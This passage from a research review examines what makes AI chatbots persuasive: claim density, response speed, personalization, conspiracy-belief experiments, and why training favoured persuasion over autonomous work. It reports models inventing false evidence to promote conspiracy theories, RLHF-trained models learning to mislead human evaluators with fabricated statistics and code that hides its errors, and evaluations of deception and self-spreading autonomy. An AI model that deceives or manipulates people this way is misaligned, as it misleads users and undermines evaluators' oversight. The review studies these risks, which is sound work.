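The researchers also randomly assigned the models one of eight instructions. Telling a model to use information worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Deep canvassing and moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, both did worse than the basic instruction.

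To find out why, the team had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim in about 91,000 conversations, and it found 466,769. Professional fact-checkers who counted the claims in a sample of messages largely agreed with GPT-4o's counts. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, about 0.3 points per extra claim. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its instructions stressed information, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

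Claim density explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions, and 75 per cent among the companies' models. With open models, however, the reward model raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points while adding only about 1.2 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for less than a fifth of the gain, so the reward model must have improved something besides the number of claims.

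### Slowing the AI down

The 2026 experiments tested the idea more directly. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made one version of the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its replies as short as the debaters'. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day until replies averaged 55 words.

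When the AI was slowed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. People talked to the slowed AI for as many turns as to the normal one, so the drop wasn't caused by people leaving early. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how much they enjoyed the chat and how well the AI understood them.

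The researchers then compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Differences in claim density explained 89 per cent of the variation in the groups' average effects. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the AI no longer had a detectable advantage over people.

Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the slowed or the normal AI, the experiment is strong evidence that speed and length together caused the lead. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims caused it, because the slowed AI also had less room to explain its points and left people waiting. When the researchers analysed claims and words together, claims were more closely associated with persuasion, but the researchers didn't vary the number of claims while holding length constant. The pattern across 13 groups could also have other causes, since debaters differ from random crowd workers in more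 than the number of facts they mention.

The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive, which fits the account poorly. The debaters' 54 per cent increase in claims was only about 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they ended up making four or five. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or had some other strength that made up for making fewer.

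### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion. Each claim may persuade a little by itself. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

If the second explanation is right, a persuader who could guess the decisive argument would need only that argument. If the third is right, padding a message with trivial facts would work, at least until people learned to ignore them. Another possible explanation is that long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections. In that case, the AI's effects would be expected to fade faster than those of human persuaders, but they didn't.

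Research on conspiracy theories gives some support to the second explanation. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect remained two months later. Many psychologists had thought that facts could hardly change such beliefs, because the beliefs meet psychological needs.

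A follow-up, *Just the facts*, tested eight versions of such conversations on 1,297 people. The AI still reduced belief when it was concise, when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade, and when participants knew that it was meant to change their minds. It failed only when it had to argue without counterevidence. The study attributes the effect mainly to facts that address a person's own reasons for believing. This explanation fits poorly with the idea that the number of facts alone persuades people, although even the concise AI may have supplied several.

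Relevance may also explain why conversation can work better than a fact sheet. After the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, some Democrats thought it was staged and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 789 US adults, some of whom discussed their theory about the attempt with an AI. The conversations reduced belief compared with a control group that either read a fact sheet or chatted about something else.

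The AI's apparent identity seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people that varied whether the AI appeared to be a machine or a human expert. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, belief fell by about 12 points on average, and neither the label nor a more human-like tone made a measurable difference.

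### Two findings that point elsewhere

The 2025 Yale experiments used the same information instruction as the British ones, and Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from it. The table shows how many percentage points each newer model added to the share of people who took the side it argued for.

| Model | Basic instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
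| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The drop for GPT-5 is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4.1 also did worse with the information instruction in the earlier experiment, at 12.7 points instead of 17.1.

Newer models may already give so many facts that asking for more mainly crowds out other things. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a newer model made about 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 British study. The researchers think the newer model is the most likely reason for the difference but caution that this was not a controlled comparison. Even if they are right, that wouldn't explain why only the GPT models lost so much.

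Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate how prominently each of 4,790 conversations used ten strategies. Conversations with more named sources and numbers moved people no further than others. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, were associated with the largest shifts, and rebutting the other person with smaller ones. Chen and colleagues warn that these associations don't establish causes. A chatbot may suggest a phone call because someone is already being persuaded, and argue most with people who resist. The results for the two instructions are much better evidence of cause, because Chen and colleagues assigned those at random.

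Chen and colleagues also question the opposite kind of test, in which researchers forbid a model to use facts, because the ban may make the model worse in general. Any loss of persuasiveness might then not be due to the missing facts. Lin and colleagues used this kind of test in their study of voters. The same objection applies to the failed condition in *Just the facts*.

In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues looked for features of the chats that might explain Claude's lead over human persuaders. The only one that clearly helped to explain it was Claude's greater use of "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally". The researchers suggest that Claude may have been more persuasive partly because it expressed more conviction.

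However, maximizers accounted for only about 1.4 of the 7.9 points in that analysis. The number of words accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. Claude may therefore have won mainly by writing more. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer maximizers than its human rivals, and adjusting for such words didn't reduce its lead. Confidence may matter more in a trivia quiz, where people can't look up the answer and have to judge whether their partner knows it.

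### Truth and persuasion

In the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the most persuasive methods tended to lower that share. The information instruction cut it from 78 to 62 per cent for the newer GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate, for the average condition.

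The models may make false claims because they make so many claims overall. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable, because fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made the open models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

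Listeners can't be relied on to catch inaccurate claims. Participants in the 2026 experiments barely noticed them, and their feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of these theories false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version, which has safeguards, had about the same effects. People rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger than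 those against them, and found the two sides equally unbiased.

The researchers then told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but now raised it by only 4.6. In about one in seven conversations, it didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it instead. Even when it followed its instructions, it raised belief only about 64 per cent as much as before.

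This is compatible with the finding that making things up added nothing, because the subjects were different. Most policy questions have plenty of true arguments on either side. A false conspiracy theory has fewer facts in its favour, so a model that has to be accurate has less material, though it can still arrange true facts misleadingly. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguments for the conspiracies still raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

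In the last experiment, the researchers gave four newer models permission to invent evidence.

| Model arguing for a conspiracy | Did as instructed | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy when told to promote it, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions. Among the three models that mostly complied, the one that told the fewest falsehoods raised belief in the conspiracy the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but nothing in these results suggests that a model becomes more persuasive by lying more.

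The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their conspiracy theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief to below its starting level, although this correction came immediately and people outside a study may never get one. Arguments against conspiracies also greatly changed what people said they would share on social media, while arguments for them had little effect.

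### Skill, or an advantage of typing?

The AI's persuasiveness depends on skill as well as speed. When slowed, it only tied with the coached debaters, which suggests that its advantage over them came from speed. But those debaters included world champions with hours of practice, so tying with them still takes considerable skill. Writing 37 relevant claims in one conversation also requires knowing them and fitting them to what the other person has just said.

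The tie may understate the AI's skill at human speed. The researchers' information instruction suits long messages, and another approach might work better in 55 words. The AI also spent the 92 seconds waiting, while the debaters used that time to think and write.

A campaign that works by text message can use the AI at full speed, so it hardly matters there whether the AI's advantage comes from volume or from understanding people better. The difference matters more for predictions. An advantage from volume should shrink wherever people won't read long messages, and it can't grow without limit, because people can take in only so much. A persuader that understood people better than anyone else would keep its lead even in short messages.

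## Whether personal information makes the models more persuasive

Personalization means adapting a message to information about the person receiving it. The best-known evidence that it makes AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment with 900 Americans. Each participant spent about ten minutes debating a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, with either GPT-4 or another participant. In half the conditions, the opponent saw six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The topics fell into three levels, according to how strongly people tend to feel about them. This 2 by 2 by 3 design gave 12 conditions with 50 debates each.

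Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2 per cent (plausible range 26.0 to 160.7 per cent), compared with a human opponent who had no such data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 per cent, which could be due to chance. The data didn't detectably help the human debaters, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to read it and write their arguments.

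### What an 81 per cent rise in odds means

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of the people who debate a human end up agreeing, the odds of agreement are 1. Raising those odds by 81.2 per cent gives 1.812, which means that about 64 per cent agree, an increase of 14 percentage points. The table shows the same calculation for several invented starting points.

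| Share who agree after debating a human | Odds | Odds raised by 81.2% | Share who agree after debating GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.78 | 44% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.81 | 64% |
| 80% | 4.00 | 7.25 | 88% |

This rise in odds adds at most 15 percentage points to the share, whatever its starting value. In a simpler analysis, personalized GPT-4 led humans by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, or about 9 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

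Salvi and colleagues also report that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4 per cent of the time. This restates the rise in odds (1.812 divided by 2.812 is 0.644) and excludes ties, the pairs in which the two were equally persuasive. If 40 per cent of pairs were ties, for example, GPT-4 would be ahead in 39 per cent of all pairs and behind in 21 per cent. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* later quotes the 64.4 per cent without mentioning ties, and *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* reports the rise in odds as an 87 per cent rise in the "likelihood" of changing someone's mind.

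### The comparison that matters

A bigger problem is that the 81.2 per cent compares an AI that had personal data with humans who had none, so it doesn't show what the data contributed. That requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference between the two, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) said in an *Author Correction* in September 2026 that this was a calculation error. The data raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7 per cent, but the plausible range runs from a fall of 2.9 per cent to a rise of 127.6 per cent. The experiment was too small to tell whether the data helped a lot or not at all.

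It is also unclear how the data would have helped. The researchers found no meaningful difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without it. They suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues when it had the data, but they haven't established this. Length probably doesn't explain GPT-4's success, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage and the humans wrote more.

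### Tailoring to demographic facts

A much larger experiment compared personalized and generic messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words for 8,587 Americans. Some read a generic message, and others read one tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as age, religion and party. A third group read messages tailored to the wrong facts. The table shows how much each kind of message changed people's views compared with a control group that read nothing.

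| Issue | Generic (points) | Tailored to correct facts | Tailored to wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, correctly tailored messages were not detectably more or less persuasive than generic ones, though they were clearly less persuasive on China and somewhat less persuasive on NATO. Messages based on nine facts were about as persuasive as those based on one.

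In the NATO results, the generic message worked best, and that is what a campaign without personal data would send everyone. Correctly tailored messages still did far better than wrongly tailored ones, so researchers who compared only those two might have concluded that personalization works.

Personalization can help only if different people respond to different arguments and the persuader guesses correctly often enough who responds to what. Suppose a campaign has two arguments for a new railway. The argument about jobs moves city residents by 6 points and villagers by 10, while the argument about clean air moves city residents by 8 and villagers by 7. If the two groups are the same size, telling everyone about jobs moves people by 8 points on average. Giving each group its better argument raises the average by only one point, to 9, and giving each its worse argument lowers it to 6.5. To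 beat the single message, the campaign would have to choose the better argument for more than 60 per cent of the people in each group.

Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that political messages tend to move different groups by similar amounts, which would leave little to gain from tailoring them. They also suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or relied on a stereotype that put people off.

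Another large study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result with more personal data. Its experiments on immigration and school education included a total of 3,681 Americans. GPT-4 tailored messages using details including people's income, occupation, religion, home town and politics. These messages were about as persuasive as its generic ones, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points.

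### Is personality more useful than demographics?

Teeny and Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological characteristics, so it was unsurprising that they found no benefit. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, which Matz co-wrote, reports that ChatGPT could write effective messages for people with particular personalities or moral values. Its seven sub-studies covered marketing, politics and health. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) studied political advertisements tailored to personality and warned of a "manipulation machine" that could exploit individual vulnerabilities without human input.

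Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answer that party, race and age strongly shape political views, and that campaigns can actually get this information. They note that several of the studies Teeny and Matz cite lack some strengths of their own study, such as a large sample and a direct measure of attitude change in a randomised experiment. But they agree that their result doesn't show that personalization can't work, and they expect other methods may find a benefit.

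Advertising research shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of matching a message to someone's personality. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, had GPT-3.5 write one-line phone advertisements aimed at either people who are open to new ideas or people prone to anxiety. People who scored high on openness liked the advertisement aimed at them more than other people did, and their intention to buy averaged 4.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.69 for the others. Anxious people rated the advertisement aimed at them slightly lower than other people did. But researchers can't randomly assign personality, and the experiment had no untailored advertisement, so open people may have liked the phone more regardless of the tailoring.

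GPT-3.5's tailored advertisements were about as popular as human-written ones. The AI's clearest advantage came in a second experiment, where newer models used general techniques such as appeals to authority, without any personal data, and 59.1 per cent of people preferred the AI's advertisement to a human's. The second experiment also used different images and a different measure, so it doesn't show that general techniques work better than personalization.

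### When the information is wrong

Personal data can be out of date or belong to someone else, and a message tailored to it may be less persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts' wrongly tailored messages were, on average, about half as persuasive as their generic ones.

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, studied the same problem with appeals for cancer charities. Across two experiments, 1,300 Americans in total each saw six short posts and could divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were tailored to roughly the opposite kind of person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

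Participants rated the AI's wrongly tailored posts as less persuasive than its generic ones (4.55 versus 4.94 on a seven-point scale in the second experiment) and were less likely to "like" them. Human-written posts showed no clear penalty for wrong tailoring. Perhaps the AI followed the profile more closely than the human writers did, which would do more harm when the profile was wrong. The effect on donations is less certain, because wrongly tailored posts received less money than generic ones in the first experiment but about the same amount in the second.

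Correct tailoring had mixed results too. In the first experiment, it didn't raise donations above those for generic posts. In the second, the average tailored post received 13.7 per cent of the bonus and the average generic post 11.1 per cent, with human and AI posts combined. The AI posts were reused from the first experiment, but the human posts came from new writers, who had written the tailored ones for people like themselves. The new writers may therefore partly explain why tailoring did better in the second experiment, although the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring helped.

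### Tailoring to a person's own reasons

A person's age and party say little about why they oppose a particular policy, so it might help more to tell the model their reasons. In their 2025 experiments on British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in three ways:

- In the first experiment, they gave the model the person's initial rating and a written explanation of it.
- In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations that included this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
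- In the second and third, they gave all of this to the reward model that chose the most promising reply.

Personalization added an average of 0.43 points to the persuasive effect across the three methods, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalization did on average.

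This is good evidence that personalization helps a little. But the comparison may understate the value of knowing someone's reasons, because people could also tell the models without personal data why they disagreed. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of knowing the reasons beforehand, which would be small if a model can learn most of what it needs in the first few turns.

A person's reasons for a belief may matter more when the belief is unusual. Costello and colleagues suspected that corrections of conspiracy theories often fail because they aren't detailed or personal enough, since committed believers tend to know a lot about their theory. But their experiment didn't compare GPT-4 Turbo's tailored rebuttals with untailored ones.

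### Adapting during a conversation

A model can also personalize without prior data about a person, by responding to what they say. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation was much more persuasive than a single message. This might be because the model adapted, but a conversation also gives it room for more claims. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage for six-turn conversations, even though the model also had people's demographic details. It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. To isolate adaptation, an experiment would have to hold the length and number of claims constant and vary only whether the model responds to the person.

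Small studies have combined personalization with other changes. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) found in *Tailored Truths* that GPT-4o-mini was more persuasive than static human-written arguments when it debated people and used both their personal data and invented statistics. The study had only 33 participants and gave the model several advantages, so it provides little evidence of how much the personal data helped.

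In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 Turbo information that people hadn't chosen to share. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four spoken conversations with the model, which argued against their opinions. In two, the model received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. People moved towards the model's position in 53 per cent of the conversations with these measurements and 26 per cent of those without. For the first two conversations, participants didn't know that the model might be receiving the measurements.

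The difference is large, but the measurements may not have caused it. When the model received them, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It asked fewer questions in these conversations, so it may have been more persuasive because it was more assertive. A group whose model received the same instructions but someone else's heart rate would help separate these explanations. In a preliminary test, the instructions alone rarely produced replies that judges recognized as adapted to emotion, which is some evidence that the measurements mattered. But that test didn't measure whether the replies persuaded anyone.

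### Months of history

None of these experiments tested a model with a record of months of conversations with the person it was trying to persuade. Such a record could show which arguments had changed the person's mind before, what they worry about and whose opinion they respect. A covert experiment on Reddit used details inferred from people's past posts, but private conversations could reveal far more. Even simple personalization has been studied little, and only one study in Hölbling and colleagues' review of AI persuasion had explicitly used it.

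Developers are already designing systems that use personal information to persuade. *MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasive agent for repeated interactions over several years. It stores past conversations, the person's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked, and how the person makes concessions. But the system is built around personas, or user profiles, which can't show how real people would respond after years of contact.

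The small gains from demographic facts are weak evidence about an assistant that remembers a user's history, because a record of what has persuaded someone is much more directly useful than their age. But a long history would help only if people differ enough in what persuades them, and many political arguments seem to work about equally well on everyone. People might also trust a familiar assistant more, whatever it remembers about them. Researchers could separate the effects of memory and familiarity by recruiting long-term users and randomly switching off the assistant's memory for half of them before it tries to persuade them. Both groups would be equally familiar with the assistant, so a difference in persuasive effect would come from the remembered information.

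## Why training favoured persuasion over autonomous work, and whether the gap remains

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it could write political arguments about as persuasive as a person's. Working alone, it could usually finish only software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. One explanation for this gap is that models learn from text full of arguments, and human raters then reward whatever convinces them. Mistakes that would ruin a long task also matter less in a conversation. Evidence supports each part of this explanation but also suggests that each is incomplete. More recently, developers have adopted a kind of training that favours autonomous work instead.

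### What models learn from text

Pretraining data includes enormous numbers of complete pieces of persuasion, such as newspaper columns, sermons, sales letters and lawyers' closing speeches. Learning to predict the next words in these texts trains a model on much the same task it later performs when persuading someone in conversation.

Long projects leave a poorer record, because a finished program doesn't show the two afternoons its author spent on a wrong idea, or the question to a colleague that solved the problem. Bug reports, tutorials and saved versions of software usually preserve only fragments of this. A model can therefore learn what good code looks like without learning much about how to spend eight hours producing it.

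However, text rarely records whether an argument changed anyone's mind. A model that only imitates text should be roughly as persuasive as the people who wrote it. That fits the near-tie between models and people in Hölbling and colleagues' review, but it doesn't explain how later models beat champion debaters.

If models learn to persuade from ordinary text, fairly small models should already be able to do it, and making them larger should add little. In 2024, Hackenburg and coauthors tested this on almost 26,000 people, using 720 political messages from 24 models of widely varying size. The largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Once the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, size no longer had a detectable effect. The best models' messages were already coherent and on topic every time, so making those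 models larger could add little.

Size mattered more in the later British experiments, which used conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among open models given the same post-training, ten times as much computing power added 1.8 points to the persuasive effect (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). Perhaps larger models are better at answering unfamiliar objections, which a single message never requires.

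Even so, at the average rate across all the models, adding 5 points of persuasiveness through size alone would take about 1,400 times as much computing power. Post-training can easily outweigh size. By outside estimates, Grok 3 took about twelve times as much computing power to train as GPT-4o, yet it moved people by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer version of GPT-4o.

These results support the idea that models easily learn basic persuasion from pretraining. They also suggest that the models' later lead over people came more from what developers did after pretraining.

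### What human raters reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that raters approve of, and raters who can't tell whether an answer is right have to judge it by whether it looks right. The model can then raise its score by being correct more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happens. They trained one model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. They then paid people to judge whether the models' work was correct, with more money for accurate judgements. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could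 run it on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether they were judging a model from before or after the training.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a reward based on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong work they accepted, before → after |
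|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more correct. In the first case, the evaluators' error rate ended up above 50 per cent, which is worse than chance. They spent as much time on the work as before, so they weren't being careless.

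The training made the models' errors harder to spot. Before it, the question-answering model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterwards, it argued consistently, and its invented statistics and selective quotations were more believable. The programming model's code became harder to read, and it passed the few tests evaluators tried but failed others.

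When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from what the training rewarded.

The experiment shows that training can make a model more convincing without making it more competent. But both models were tiny by 2026 standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes. For the programs, the researchers rewarded passing two easy tests as a substitute for human approval. Accepting a wrong answer about a passage is also different from changing your mind about immigration.

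### Training a model to persuade

Later studies trained models on persuasion itself, but their results differ on which method works. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model in three stages. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it would otherwise refuse requests to be more persuasive. They then trained it to imitate arguments from an earlier persuasion study. In the last stage, called preference optimization, they used pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had changed more minds.

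The researchers had 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. The average change in attitude was 0.10 points on the study's scale after the conspiracy stage, 0.18 after the imitation stage and 0.19 after preference optimization. Imitating arguments helped, but preference optimization on the pairs added no detectable gain.

Hackenburg and colleagues had found the reverse. Imitating persuasive conversations made little difference to their open models, but using a reward model to choose the best reply helped a lot. The results may differ because Dalmiere and colleagues took their pairs from the same arguments their model had already imitated, which left it little to learn. Their model had also just been trained to write like a conspiracy website, so some of its improvement in the next stage may have come from learning to write a coherent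 argument again. That would fit the 2024 finding about size.

This study's results should be interpreted cautiously. GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones, which conflicts with most other research and may mean that the texts or the measure was flawed. The researchers also report the benefit of imitation as 0.30 standard deviations, but they divided by the spread in how much people's opinions changed, rather than the spread in the opinions themselves. The spread in changes is usually smaller, so the benefit looks larger than it would in most other studies.

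Both teams trained models with rewards for, or examples of, arguments that had measurably changed opinions, whereas commercial developers have mostly trained on people's approval. Approval training plausibly made ordinary chatbots more persuasive, but these studies don't test that directly.

### How an agent's errors add up

If one mistake ruins a task and mistakes at different steps are unrelated, an agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right will complete about 37 per cent of 100-step tasks (0.99^100). At 99.9 per cent per step, it will complete about 90 per cent.

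| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

An agent that cuts its error rate per step to a tenth can complete tasks ten times as long with the same rate of success. Catching and repairing nine in ten of its mistakes would have the same effect. This explains how models could seem competent at single steps yet fail at long tasks. Agents can also catch up quickly, because an improvement that is hard to see in a single step can have a large effect over hundreds.

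A persuasive conversation is short and leaves room for mistakes, and talking to more people doesn't make the task longer. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, a campaign of 1,000 ten-minute chats is a ten-minute task.

But some persuasion is a long task. To win over a minister across six months, a model would have to remember what it had promised, notice when circumstances changed and avoid contradicting what it had said earlier. Its errors could accumulate just as they do for an agent writing software. Almost all persuasion experiments have tested short conversations, so they provide little evidence about longer campaigns.

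Compounding errors also explain only part of why agents fail. On tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in all six of METR's runs about a third of the time and failed in all six about a third of the time. If its failures had all been unrelated slips, each of these results would be expected on only a few per cent of the tasks. This suggests that GPT-5 often failed because it lacked a particular skill or piece of knowledge, and that more attempts wouldn't have helped.

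The difficulty of shorter tasks doesn't fit the simple calculation either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. If errors accumulated steadily over that time, a model that solved 95 per cent of the two-minute tasks would solve only 46 per cent of the 30-minute ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises much more clearly with length. Models could therefore progress much more easily from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases.

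### Training on tasks a computer can check

Developers now train models heavily on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

This addresses all three of the agents' earlier disadvantages. The model produces its own step-by-step records of long tasks, so it no longer depends on human text for them. A persuasive explanation gets no reward if the program fails its tests. An attempt that recovers from a mistake can still succeed, so training rewards the model for noticing and fixing its errors.

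The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress has accelerated on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It notes that developers have targeted these subjects and that computers can easily check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in subjects where answers are harder to check.

Tadepalli classes persuasion as a "fuzzy" task, meaning its results are difficult to evaluate. A survey experiment can measure whether a model changed someone's mind, but it needs a person for every conversation, whereas a computer can test programs without recruiting anyone. The 56,283 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model would have taken more than 8,000 hours of participants' time at the study's average of nine minutes each.

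Developers could instead have the model persuade simulated people, but they would then be rewarding whatever works on the simulation. Companies with popular chatbots have many more real conversations. They don't normally measure users' opinions before and after those conversations, but they could start.

### Comparing the two abilities by date

In early 2024, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities, including persuasion and autonomy. In the persuasion tests, the models chatted with paid participants and tried to build rapport with them, get them to click a link or persuade them to donate money. In the autonomy tests, agents attempted tasks that an AI would need to do to survive and spread on its own, such as installing a model on a rented server. The researchers found no strongly dangerous ability in either area, but persuasion and deception seemed more mature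 than autonomy. The agents failed most of their tasks without help, although they often completed some of the steps.

Agents have improved enormously since then. The table compares the two abilities using results from different studies, so the dates are only approximate.

| Date | Persuasion | Work without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | The more mature ability in Gemini 1.0 | Gemini agents failed most tasks without help |
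| March 2025 | About level with people, averaged over earlier studies | Time horizon of about an hour |
| August 2025 | More persuasive than a campaign video | About 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 |
| October 2025 to May 2026 | More persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers | From under 5 hours to about 16, the most METR could then measure reliably |
| November 2026 | No later result in these studies | Up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks |

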